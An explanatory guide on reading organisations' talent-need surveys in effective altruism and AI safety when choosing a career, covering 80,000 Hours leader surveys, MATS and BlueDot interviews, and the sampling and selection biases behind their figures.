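# How to use surveys of organisations' talent needs when choosing a career

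## What talent-need surveys are and why job seekers read them

A talent-need survey is a survey or set of interviews in which organisations report the skills or people they lack. Such surveys appear regularly in effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good, and in AI safety, the field that works to prevent harm from advanced AI. In some, leaders also put a dollar value on a recent hire.

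People choosing careers read the answers as advice. A graduate deciding between a machine learning course and a year in a government office reads that leaders want government and policy experts, and leans towards the government office. A programmer with an offer from a small charity considers staying at a bank and donating instead, but reads that a senior hire is worth a million dollars and takes the offer. Either choice may be right, but the leaders were answering a question about their own organisations, or about a whole movement, and knew nothing about the graduate or the programmer. A skill's scarcity is different from how much good a particular person would do by acquiring it, and much of the trouble people have had with these surveys comes from treating the first as a measure of the second.

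### Who asks, and on whose behalf

80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) is a typical leader survey, meaning a talent-need survey of people who run effective altruism organisations. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses the answers to help decide which careers to recommend.

Most of the leaders answered the surveys at an annual invitation-only meeting, now called the Meta Coordination Forum (MCF), which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. For the 2024 meeting, the Centre asked Rethink Priorities, a research group, to design the questions. Some of the questions are more useful to funders than to job seekers. For example, leaders estimated how large a one-year grant their organisation could take before the extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as its current spending.

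The intended reader also affects which average a survey report emphasises. Rethink Priorities concentrated on the mean when it described what a hire is worth, because the mean is better for adding up the value of many hires or judging a recruitment scheme. It also warned that the mean can be far above the value of a typical hire. That is acceptable to a funder paying for a recruitment scheme, since a few very valuable recruits may repay the whole cost. But a job seeker is only one hire, so the mean may greatly overstate the value they are likely to have.

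Ryan Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) draws on 31 interviews conducted by MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, so that its programme would keep meeting the needs of safety teams. For its 2026 report, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to learn how training programmes could better prepare candidates. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is a smaller survey by another training organisation. A programme that trains a hundred people can respond to a shortage of managers by admitting more people who would manage well. A job seeker has only her own abilities to work with, so the same finding is less useful to her.

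One survey addresses job seekers directly. For its newsletter *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 people running AI safety organisations whom they expected to hire, which qualities were hardest to find, and how newcomers could build the skills to get a job.

### The 2015 argument for talent over money

The surveys grew out of an argument about donations. Early effective altruists mostly asked how to spend money well. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, looked for charities that could use more money, and the movement's most distinctive career was earning to give, which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. For a programmer who earns $200,000 and gives away $60,000, this is a good plan if the $60,000 does more good than the programmer could do by working on the problem directly.

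In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Benjamin Todd argued that this history had skewed the search, because people who look for funding gaps find them. His best example was a proposal that 50 to 80 per cent of the movement should earn to give in the long run. The argument relied on the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs only a couple of people to run and can absorb millions of dollars. But GiveWell had picked that charity because it was short of money, not people. Todd pointed out that anyone who started from GiveWell, which needed staff but not much extra money, would conclude that most people should not earn to give.

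He defined a cause as short of a talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than adding a sum equal to the worker's salary. By this definition, he thought most of the causes that effective altruists favoured were shorter of people than of money, and he expected the imbalance to grow. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, might eventually give away as much as $8 billion. He saw nothing comparable that would increase the supply of people able to do the work, and while a donor can fill a funding gap quickly, building a trusted team takes years.

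Todd himself listed exceptions and objections. Charities that campaigned against factory farming had plenty of keen volunteers but too little money to hire them. Direct cash transfers to very poor people could use huge sums. Anyone's money can help fill a funding gap, but a skill gap can only be filled by people with that skill. Todd thought this last point showed that the movement had been right to begin with funding, but that it was time to move on.

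The point is harder to dismiss for an individual. The 2015 argument is reasonable as a claim about how a movement should divide its effort, but it gives no reader reason to think that she has X or could get it.

Todd also suggested measuring the gap by asking leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. 80,000 Hours had already asked four biomedical research professors a similar question, and two of them named figures in the millions for an especially good researcher. Separately, Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston had polled 15 leaders of effective altruist organisations about their most pressing needs. The later leader surveys include both kinds of question.

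### The leader surveys and the confusion of 2018

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) was a fuller version of a survey from the year before. Most of its 38 respondents answered at the leaders' meeting in Oakland that August. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated how much a lack of talent held their organisations back at 2.5, and a lack of funding at 1.2. 80,000 Hours put links to vacancies next to the results. It told readers who were unsure of their situation that there was "huge value" in finding out whether they might fit such a job, and that if they did, it was probably their highest-impact option. This helps explain why people took the survey for career advice.

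The June 2018 survey, with 37 respondents, produced similar figures of 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding. By then readers had noticed an oddity: the organisations said they would give up very large donations to keep a recent hire, yet they were adding staff slowly. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) addressed this complaint on 12 October. It estimated that they had made roughly 30 to 50 hires over the previous year, which was more than critics supposed but still gradual. On the same day 80,000 Hours edited its report of the 2018 survey to make the conclusions clearer.

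### What "valuable" can mean

Part of the muddle was that leaders, donors and applicants were using "valuable" for several different things.

Average value is the total value of a group of staff divided by their number. Marginal value is what one more person adds, given everyone already there. 80,000 Hours' *Recap* (2019) gives figures for GiveWell, which then had about 25 employees and moved around $100 million a year to its top charities, an average of $4 million each. If a twenty-sixth employee improved the use of that money by one per cent, their marginal value would be about $1 million a year. The hire's value-add is what remains after subtracting salary, management time and the other costs of hiring.

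Replaceability is how much of a hire's contribution the next candidate would have made. Suppose a charity's first choice for a post would add $60,000 of value a year and its second choice $50,000. Hiring the first choice instead of the second gains the charity $10,000 a year. An applicant who credits herself with the whole $60,000 is mostly counting value the second choice would have added.

Personal fit is how well a particular person would perform in a particular role, compared with others who might do it. Suppose two graduates have the same statistics degree, but one finds the errors in a dataset in an afternoon and enjoys it, while the other needs a week and dreads the next one. News of a shortage of statisticians should influence the first graduate's career choice much more than the second's.

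Absolute advantage means being better at a task than someone else. Comparative advantage means being relatively better at one role than another, compared with the other people available, and it may not be in the role you do best. Suppose Ana would contribute 10 units of value a year in research or 9 in operations (the hiring, budgets and systems that keep an organisation running), and Ben would contribute 8 in research or 3 in operations. Ana is better than Ben at both, and she is better at research than at operations. But together they contribute 17 units if Ana does operations and Ben does research, and only 13 if they swap, so Ana's comparative advantage is in operations.

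A job seeker can't work out her comparative advantage from her own abilities alone. She also needs to know what other candidates can do, and this is probably the best reason for her to read a talent-need survey. When leaders say that they cannot find good operations staff, they give her some evidence that few other candidates are good at operations.

### Todd's case against the word "talent"

In November 2018 Todd went back over his own slogan. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* is a list of nine misconceptions, of which the first matters most: fields are rarely short of talent in general. They are short of specific skills. Work on AI, as he saw it then, needed

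- machine learning researchers who understood AI safety, especially ones able to define new lines of work;
- people who could run nonprofits of under 50 staff or academic institutes, and who understood the long-term issues;
- strategy and policy researchers who could bring order to questions that nobody had yet framed properly;
- people with the expertise and standing to take influential government posts, who also knew and cared about the issue.

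Most gifted people, including a gifted chemist, fit none of these descriptions. Yet "talent constrained" sounds as if organisations need anyone able, and as if the applicants they reject lack talent, when those applicants may be extremely talented in some other way. The narrower the profile an organisation needs, the harder it is to hire for. Todd therefore reached nearly the opposite conclusion to readers: a reported talent gap may be evidence that most people cannot easily help to close it.

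He proposed talking instead about bottlenecks, the resources that fields most need to make progress. A skill bottleneck is the specific skill whose shortage most limits a field. Money, new ideas, political influence or coordination can also be the bottleneck. An organisation can be short of both money and skills, or of neither. One with a simple plan that needs many expensive and hard-to-find staff may be short of both. Several organisations in the 2018 survey reported being short of neither, and Todd suggested that management capacity, among other things, might be holding them back. The bottleneck also differs between problems (global health was much shorter of money than work on global catastrophes was) and can change within a couple of years.

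Todd did keep one precise use for the old phrase. He calls an organisation talent constrained when a person who could take a reasonably important job there would "typically contribute more to that organisation by taking the job" than by earning to give. This definition covers only people who could get an offer and doesn't specify how many of them exist, so an organisation could meet it while rejecting nearly everyone who applied.

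80,000 Hours notes a weakness of this definition in a footnote. Suppose, with invented dollar amounts, that organisation A needs a chief operating officer and organisation B needs a lead community organiser. Neither is very short of money, and each hire would add $300,000 of value a year. The best candidates for A could earn a lot in business and donate perhaps $200,000 a year, while the best candidates for B could donate perhaps $20,000. Taking the job therefore beats earning to give by $100,000 at A and by $280,000 at B. By this definition B is far more talent constrained, but only because the private sector pays community organisers badly. The 2015 definition is less affected by this problem because it compares a worker with their salary rather than with what they could have donated, but it doesn't measure how badly an organisation needs someone either.

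Todd's remedy also depends on how specific the labels are. In 2018 leaders picked from headings such as "operations" and "management", and at the 2024 forum they rated "leadership/strategy". These are narrower than "talent" but still cover jobs with little in common. The 2025 list of hard-to-find people from 80,000 Hours came closer to what Todd had asked for. It included descriptions that readers can check themselves against, such as Mandarin speakers and European citizens who already knew the AI safety field.

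### The surveys since 2019

In April 2019 80,000 Hours put a notice on its 2015, 2017 and 2018 pages, warning that they might mislead anyone who did not also read the clarification. In May it said that mistakes were probably inflating the dollar figures, and recommended "against leaning on these numbers when making career decisions". It still believed, for other reasons, that some of the jobs had a very large impact. While drafting a better question, it again found that different audiences needed different questions. These audiences were people choosing between a job and earning to give, people choosing between employers, and donors choosing where to give. It expected to have to choose one group to serve.

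The leaders' meeting began in 2016 as the Leaders Forum, became the Coordination Forum in 2020 and has been called the Meta Coordination Forum since 2022, according to the EA Forum's reference page of that name. Organisers have surveyed the attendees every time but have published only some of the results, including those of 2019, 2023 and 2024. As of June 2026 the page listed several memos from the 2025 forum but no survey, so the 2024 results, which Rethink Priorities published in January 2025, appear to be the latest from a public leader survey.

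The newer material, which includes the two MATS reports, the 2025 newsletter and BlueDot's interviews, is patchy and nearly all about AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review for people considering careers in the field and organisations planning strategy, draws on about three years of posts and documents, collected in late April 2026. Its findings are most uncertain on policy and governance, where the fullest public account of what employers wanted dated from 2023. It also warns that in many cases the only available sources are outdated or unreliable.

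## Finding out what organisations say they need

In June 2018 80,000 Hours asked leaders two questions about skills. Which types of talent would their own organisation need more of over the next five years? And which would effective altruism as a whole need more of? For each question they could pick up to six items from a list of 23. 80,000 Hours had covered the same ground in 2017 with a slightly different list. These are the votes for a few of the skills:

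| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole community, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole community, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Government and policy experts | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning and AI expertise | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Web development | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Software development | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
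| Philosophers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In 2018, respondents cast 183 votes across all 23 skills for what their own organisations needed. With at most six votes each, at least 31 people must have answered the question. Only 37 people took part in the survey, so between 54 and 65 per cent of those who answered chose operations.

A vote means only that a respondent put a skill in their top six. A leader who has spent a year failing to find a finance director casts one vote for operations, and so does a leader who could use some help with events. Respondents didn't have to say how many people they wanted, or how soon.

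The ranking also depends on how the list divides skills up. The top item in 2017 was "good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what's important", with 20 votes for respondents' own organisations and 21 for the community. The 2018 list didn't include it. The nearest items were setting the right priorities (10 and 15), forecasting (6 and 6) and broad general knowledge (6 and 3), and with the votes split among these, operations came top. Leaders still cared about judgement. In the same survey, they said their hiring decisions most often depended on general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement, and they showed less interest in specific skills.

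Low scores are easy to misread too. 80,000 Hours suspected that most of the lowest-scoring skills ranked there because many people in the community already had them, and it attributed the philosophers' score to a glut of philosophy graduates. In 2017, when philosophers were also last, it pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute, an academic research centre, was still hiring them. The low score is better read as a sign that philosophers face competition than as evidence that philosophy is useless to these organisations.

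### Jobs at the organisation and needs of the community

In both years, leaders most often chose government and policy experts as what the community needed, but few wanted them for their own organisations. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether the leaders meant people who would work in government, work on policy at organisations outside the community, or found new policy organisations.

Leaders' votes on what their own organisations need are the better guide to where a job seeker might find a vacancy. A civil servant might read that 23 leaders want government experts and apply to the organisations in the survey, but only seven leaders named her skill as a priority for their own staff. The other votes mostly refer to jobs at ministries, legislatures and think tanks, whose recruiters took no part in the survey and have their own criteria. The 23 votes give her some reason to stay in policy work,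 but they don't mean the surveyed organisations would hire her.

Web development shows the opposite gap, with six votes as a need at the leaders' own organisations and none as a shortage in the whole community. Marketing had seven and one. Someone with these skills might well find a job at one of the organisations, even though hardly any leader thought the community was short of them. Operations and management scored highly on both questions.

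The community votes are also weaker evidence, because leaders know less about organisations they don't run. When the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours repeated the two questions in the 2019 leader survey, more leaders chose operations for their own organisation than for the community. The write-up suggested that leaders might wrongly think other organisations had closed the gap.

Views about which problems matter most also affect the community votes. Eighteen leaders in 2018 thought a fund for improving the long-term future was the most cost-effective of four donation funds, and only one chose the fund for global development. Experts on the developing world got two votes as a need of respondents' own organisations and three as a need of the community. These low counts aren't good evidence that the field of global health has little need for such experts.

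### Ratings of how short organisations are of people and money

In 2018, leaders rated talent constraints at 2.8 out of 4 on average and funding constraints at 1.5. These ratings show that leaders felt the shortage of people more, but not that it was nearly twice as bad, because the steps on the scale have no fixed size. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had also asked a more concrete question, which 18 people answered. On average, they thought their organisation would do 36 per cent more good if its funding doubled, and 48 per cent more if its pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, doubled. The estimated benefit is still greater for applicants than for funding, but the gap is much smaller than the ratings suggest.

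The 2019 survey, which 33 of 56 invitees answered, described the ends of its scale, which now ran from 1 to 5. For funding, 1 meant that cost was never a practical limit, and 5 meant that the organisation was considering shrinking to avoid running out of money. For talent, 1 meant that the organisation could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, had the capacity to absorb them, or had the money. A 5 meant that it couldn't get any of the people it needed to grow, or was losing good staff.

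Under that wording, an organisation with fifty excellent applicants and nobody free to supervise them would not count as short of talent. Average ratings barely changed from 2018, but leaders could now add other constraints in their own words, and they mentioned management and the capacity to bring in new staff far more than anything else. One leader said they would have hired more researchers if the organisation had been able to supervise them better.

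### The change from votes to ratings

The 2019 survey used the same format as the 2018 survey, so the votes are roughly comparable. Adjusted for the different numbers of respondents and votes, operations received 16 fewer votes across the two questions in 2019, the largest fall of any skill, though it still ranked sixth. Economists and other quantitative social scientists gained eight votes, as did people with good one-on-one social skills. Demand stayed high for management, research, setting priorities, and government and policy expertise.

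In 2024 Rethink Priorities changed the question, asking leaders attending the Meta Coordination Forum to rate how valuable it would be to recruit for each skill across the movement over the next five years, from 1 ("very low value") to 7 ("very high value"). Leadership and strategy had the highest average rating, at 6.8, while philosophical training averaged 3.0. They also rated management, government and policy expertise, and media and public engagement highly, but gave lower ratings to a wide variety of technical skills.

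Respondents in 2018 had to leave most of the list unmarked, but the 2024 rating scale let them call everything valuable. They nearly did so for personal traits, which all averaged above the midpoint. Good judgement, altruism and honesty were near the top, and analytical intelligence, ambition and hard work were somewhat lower. A skill rated "valuable to recruit for" may also be plentiful already, so a high rating doesn't show that organisations need more of it. The 2024 question also covered only the movement. It didn't ask about respondents' own organisations, and the votes on those were the part of the older surveys most useful to applicants.

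The 25 attendees also disagreed widely about most skills. An average of 4 could mean that everyone thought a skill moderately useful, or that half thought it vital and half thought it not worth hiring for. In the second case, a job seeker with that skill would benefit from finding out which employers rate it highly. Attendees agreed more about leadership and strategy, government and policy expertise, and operations, so those averages are safer to rely on. Rethink Priorities sent a shorter version of the survey to other organisations, but only seven people replied, too few to show whether employers outside the forum had different views.

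### What AI safety teams wanted in early 2024

The 31 MATS interviews of early 2024, which lasted between half an hour and two hours each, offer more detail on a single field. yams, Jones and colleagues, the four people at MATS who wrote up the results (Ryan Kidd was one), sorted researchers into three loose types:

- Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. A good one already knows what to run when the computers next come free.
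- Connectors link theory with experiment and create new research agendas. They usually need a long time before they produce anything important.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but are at their best managing people and projects or communicating the work.

Demand for each type depended on the employer:

| Employer | Order of need |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators, then Amplifiers |
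| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators, then Connectors |

These rankings are MATS's summary of anonymous conversations. The summary gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether nearly all of the small organisations put Iterators first or just over half did.

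The reasons are more useful than the rankings. Safety teams at AI companies wanted Iterators to clear a long backlog of experiments. Almost every job there also required very strong software skills, because a weak programmer would struggle with the company's enormous codebase. A typical small organisation existed to pursue the idea of one founder, who was a Connector and had little use for another. It didn't need an Amplifier either, since the founders could usually handle the management and had little money for extra staff. By about 20 staff, founders could no longer handle the management alone, and organisations began to look for people who could manage projects and researchers.

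People who fund independent researchers thought there were plenty of able applicants, but wanted more of them to work on established questions and fewer to propose new agendas. University researchers also mostly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than the companies or small organisations did.

yams and colleagues also considered how easily employers could find each type. Many aspiring Connectors were applying to programmes such as MATS while few organisations wanted one, unless the candidate had a record of important ideas. One interviewee complained that there were already many "idea guys" around whose ideas weren't very good. Iterators from other fields could need six months or more of retraining. Amplifiers were easier to recruit from outside, and organisations often hired them successfully with little experience of AI safety. Some growing organisations had hoped to find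 Amplifiers with a strong research vision of their own, but noticed that such people tended to be worse at compromise, and so gave priority to people who worked well with others.

This is encouraging for an experienced project manager in another industry, but less so for a recent graduate whose main strength is original ideas about AI. Kidd has since argued more strongly for Amplifiers. About 18 months after the report, he told Haimes, the host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that they were the field's low-hanging fruit, and compared them to technical programme managers. He said that few former MATS participants had taken such jobs, and that there were more programmes for founders of AI safety organisations than for Amplifiers. Kidd considers himself something of an Amplifier, so he may be a little partial, but his view fits what the growing organisations had told MATS.

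### What they wanted in late 2025

The main complaint in the 23 interviews that MATS held in the last quarter of 2025 was that technical organisations had too few senior people to mentor the many talented junior researchers entering the field. An organisation with money for five new researchers might have only one person able to guide them, and the guidance would get worse with each extra junior. So organisations became extremely selective, looking for people who could set a research direction and contribute straight away with little supervision. Some larger organisations had room for more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

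Because organisations had so little room for a bad hire, they relied most on the word of someone who had worked with the candidate. The referee had to be calibrated, meaning that their praise reliably distinguished a very good researcher from a good one. Ordinary academic references don't do this. One complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". An opinion from a known AI safety researcher counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Research fellowships, which are temporary training posts with a mentor, matter partly because the mentor can give such an opinion.

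Employers disagreed about how long such a trial should last. Some found three-month fellowship projects too short to separate independent researchers from those who work well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of about four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

MATS found two kinds of safety job at the leading AI companies: researchers, who test new ideas, and implementation staff, who build safety measures into the company's products. Implementation staff have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Their work requires years of software engineering experience, and the companies mostly fill these posts with their existing engineers. Outsiders have a better chance of getting research jobs, particularly if they have a specialism such as testing language models.

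Technical employers had the most trouble finding people with research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, keep a project to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. Iterators were still the most wanted type, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the everyday experimental work. They also saw senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code.

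MATS held fewer interviews about governance. The main gap was people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how officials make policy, and interviewees thought people could learn much of this only by working in or alongside government. They also wanted people who could explain technical matters in a memo or a meeting, work with political opponents and accept partial wins.

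Two other surveys support parts of this. The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot wanted people who could lead work without much supervision, such as an engineer who can turn vague requirements into a working system. They would accept a strong record elsewhere in place of years in AI safety if the candidate had engaged seriously with the risks of AI. Candidates also had to care about more than pay, because these organisations had under 50 people and couldn't match big technology companies' salaries.

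The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2025 seemed more open to newcomers. One to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty for AI policy jobs. Several respondents thought that, outside technical research, a short course or fellowship could teach a talented person, or someone with one to three years' experience in a relevant skill, enough about AI safety to get hired. Respondents mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. People with policy experience and good chiefs of staff were among the hardest to find. The leaders also urged applicants to publish essays, videos or software, because employers need to see that someone can do the work. Published work may be the nearest substitute for the references that MATS's interviewees relied on when no known researcher can vouch for an applicant.

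Job advertisements provide a check on what employers say. *AIS Hiring Snapshot (2026)* counted the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. About 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title. Only 6 per cent, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern" or "junior", or that the advertisement asked for no more than two years' experience. Eight organisations are too few to describe the field, and many jobs are never publicly listed, but the results fit what MATS heard about hiring better than they fit the more hopeful 2025 newsletter.

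### Jobs outside research

MATS and most other training programmes in AI safety mainly produce researchers. Two linked interview studies from 2026 cover people in other roles, especially generalists, the field's term for people in operations, organisation-building and research management. The interviewers were trying to move into such jobs themselves and were open about the possible bias.

The researchers approached about 20 organisations for their first study and obtained seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from groups working on governance or on building up the field. Respondents repeatedly described personal connections as the most reliable way in. Several employers had tried open recruitment and received few suitable applications. The head of one small research organisation reported no shortage, having filled the latest operations vacancy through a referral. An employer with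 good contacts, or an applicant who knows the right person, may therefore not notice a shortage that is serious for the field.

Employers had no agreed standard for these jobs. Some looked first for commitment to the mission because they thought a new employee could learn the rest. Others put professional competence first and thought that anyone willing to accept the pay had already shown some commitment. They disagreed about research managers too. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without a research background, while another thought a newcomer could pick up the context in weeks. Most relied on work tests when hiring for operations. In these tests, applicants do a sample of the job, which at least gives outsiders a chance to show what they can do.

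The second study added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people who lead organisations or match candidates to jobs. The career changers had an average of 15 years' experience in law, government, technology and other fields. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the career changers eventually felt they couldn't keep trying, and five put their efforts into their own projects.

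One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. Other employers were less impressed by their candidates. At one organisation, people with excellent operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Three organisations had difficulty judging experience from outside the field, so they were probably rejecting some good candidates as well as weak ones.

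Two organisations that launched a training programme for generalists in April 2026 gave a bleaker account of the applicants. They estimated that a research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified people, while other vacancies might draw hundreds of applications but no more than five from people with the right commitment, knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They had an interest in finding a shortage, since they were about to train people to fill it. They thought professional experience from elsewhere was usually enough for jobs in finance, legal work and human resources, but that candidates for programme management and similar jobs needed to know the field well. An accountant new to the field could therefore have better prospects than a programme manager who is also new to it and has an equally good CV.

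Funders also report a shortage. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers (2026)* mainly argues that the field has too few people able to decide which projects should receive money. It also mentions a lack of founders, but argues that grantmakers with more time could go out and find some. In a comment, the writer Scott Alexander asked why charities couldn't hire some of the bright young people who want such work. He recalled Julian Hazell, who wrote an earlier version of the argument, telling him that the job needed relatively senior people focused on AI safety, perhaps with six or more years' experience.

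### Why different employers give different answers

Organisations nearly always say they need people who can run things. This need appears as operations and management in 2018, leadership in 2024, Amplifiers in the MATS interviews and chiefs of staff in the 2025 survey. The wording differs and some respondents probably took part more than once, but charities, small research groups and fast-growing technical organisations have little else in common, so their agreement is still some evidence of a real need. The demand for policy experience is nearly as consistent. Leaders placed it high among the whole movement's needs from 2017 to 2024, and people hiring for AI governance jobs were still looking for it in late 2025.

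Differences between employers explain many of the disagreements between surveys. Software development ranked near the bottom of the list in 2018, with four votes and two, yet in 2024 almost every job on the safety teams of large AI companies required excellent software skills. The leaders surveyed in 2018 mostly ran charities and research institutes that needed few programmers. A software engineer who read only the 2018 survey might give up the skill that the AI companies cared about most.

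The amount of experience needed also depends on the role. The leaders told 80,000 Hours that one to three years may be plenty for an AI policy job, but a technical research group with nobody free to supervise wants someone who can already set a research agenda. A 25-year-old who has spent two years in a parliamentary office may therefore be ready for a policy job, while one who has spent two years on machine learning experiments may not be ready to join such a group.

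The size of an employer can matter as much as its field. Suppose a project manager at an engineering firm has taken a course in AI safety and wants to move into the field. Going by the 2024 interviews, a technical organisation of six people would probably have had no post for her, because its founders did the managing. One with 20 staff might have ranked her above another researcher. The safety team at a large AI company also wanted people like her, but wanted Iterators more.

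## Checking who answered and what shaped their answers

A project manager who reads that growing organisations want people like her can judge how far to believe it by checking whom the surveyors invited, who replied, what the respondents stood to gain and how long they thought about their answers. Most of this information is in methodology notes, appendices and comment threads, which few job seekers read. Before the work began, the fund that paid for the 2024 survey warned that readers might defer to the results without asking whether they applied to their own situation.

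### Who was invited

No leader survey drew its respondents at random. In its 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours tried to reach at least one person at every organisation that had full-time staff and whose founders strongly identified with effective altruism, and added some community leaders who worked elsewhere. These criteria for organisations left out the Against Malaria Foundation and Mercy for Animals, although people in the movement donate to both. The sample included only one person from DeepMind and one from OpenAI, and each person's answers were averaged with 36 others, so an engineer who hoped to work at either company would have learned almost nothing about its hiring from the results.

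Of the 2018 respondents, ten worked on the long-term future, eight on research about priorities and seven on building the movement, but only four on animal welfare and two on poverty. Jacy Reese, who had answered the 2017 survey, raised a similar imbalance in that year's sample under 80,000 Hours' forum post announcing the results. Reese objected to presenting the survey as one of effective altruism's leaders in general, and pointed out that the surveyors themselves favoured the causes that ranked highest. Rob Wiblin, then 80,000 Hours' research director, replied that any definition has borderline cases and that he had listed the organisations so that readers could judge for themselves. He was more worried about GiveWell, whose staff had given him almost no numbers. He also acknowledged that specialists in one cause had skipped the question about causes more often than other respondents,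 which could bias the answers.

In 2019 a small team at the Centre for Effective Altruism drew up the list of invitees, looking for people who shaped the movement's direction. Commenters on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* complained about the selection. One estimated that about half the respondents were based in London and 30 per cent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another pointed out that Rethink Priorities had not been invited. The organisers would not confirm who else was on the list, because at least one organisation had asked for privacy. According to the 2019 write-up, some respondents were other staff rather than leaders, so an organisation's name on the list doesn't mean that its head took part.

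The organisers of the 2024 forum chose attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding, and invited some because they worked in communications or fundraising. The median attendee rated outreach to very rich people 7.5 times as valuable as outreach at top universities, and outreach to friendly media 5.5 times as valuable. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that the event's focus may have influenced these answers. That focus may also have raised the rating for media and public engagement skills, though nobody has tested this. A publicist therefore has more reason to be cautious about the 2024 ratings than a manager, whose skills scored well in earlier years with different invitees.

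A change in who answers a survey can also look like a change in opinion. Between 2023 and 2024, agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas fell by over a point on a seven-point scale. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but Rethink Priorities warned that it may simply reflect a change in who attended the forum.

MATS chose the organisations for its 2026 report based on its own understanding of the field. John Teichman alone conducted all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report, which MATS describes as "not a quantitative study". This is a reasonable way for a training programme to find out what employers want, but it leaves out employers MATS hadn't heard of, and MATS probably knows best the ones that already hire its graduates.

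### Who replied

Response rates varied widely. The lowest was for the shortened survey that Rethink Priorities and the Centre emailed to other organisations in 2024. The organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum also sent a separate survey to AI safety experts in 2023.

| Survey | Asked | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, 2018 | 55 | 37 | 67% |
| Leaders, 2019 | 56 | 33 | 59% |
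| AI safety experts, 2023 | 54 | 19 | 35% |
| Other organisations, 2024 | about 100 | 7 | about 7% |

People who don't reply to a survey may differ from those who do. A leader who is desperate to hire may welcome a survey about hiring, or may be too busy to open it. In 2018, 20 leaders named operations as a need of their own organisations, and 18 people ignored the survey. Assuming all 37 respondents answered that question, the share among everyone asked was 36 per cent if none of the 18 would have chosen operations, and 69 per cent if all of them would have. For the 2024 email survey, the range is too wide to be useful. If four of the seven organisations that replied were short of managers, the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 4 to 97 per cent.

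Why organisations didn't reply matters too. Rethink Priorities thinks many of its emails ended up in junk folders. Spam filtering doesn't depend on whether an organisation needs managers, so the seven replies may be less skewed than you would expect from a 7 per cent response rate.

### What 25 or seven answers can establish

Suppose a surveyor picks 25 organisations at random from a very large number, all of them reply, and 15 (60 per cent) say they are short of managers. The standard error, which measures how much such a percentage varies between random samples, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25), or about 10 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true share is plausibly anywhere between 41 and 79 per cent.

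If the surveyor draws only seven organisations and four are short of managers, the interval runs from about 25 to 84 per cent, using Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples. Even a unanimous answer from seven organisations leaves a lot of doubt about the share among all organisations. If 65 per cent of all organisations were short of managers, seven chosen at random would all be short of them about 5 per cent of the time.

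Average ratings are uncertain too. If individual ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 25 ratings is uncertain by about 0.6 points either way. With random sampling, 25 answers would be easily enough to distinguish leadership, at 6.8 in 2024, from philosophical training, at 3.0. They wouldn't reliably rank two skills a few tenths of a point apart, so a gap that small is a poor reason for a job seeker to choose one skill over another.

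These calculations allow only for chance differences in which organisations are sampled. When organisers choose whom to invite, they add an error that a larger sample doesn't remove. Suppose that half of a movement's organisations are growing, and that 80 per cent of the growing ones but only 20 per cent of the others are short of managers. The true share is 50 per cent. An organiser who invites 20 growing organisations and five others will find, on average, that 68 per cent are short of managers. Inviting 250 in the same proportions would also give 68 per cent, but with an interval of about 62 to 74 per cent, which looks precise but excludes the true share.

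How much this matters depends on where the reader wants to work. The 68 per cent figure is more useful than the 50 per cent figure to someone who would apply only to growing organisations.

### The 2018 test for bias

80,000 Hours checked whether its choice of respondents had determined its results. It gave each organisation a single vote, split among its respondents, so that Open Philanthropy's four people together counted no more than AI Impacts' one. This didn't substantially change any conclusion. In 2017 it had also weighted answers by each organisation's budget, which made little difference.

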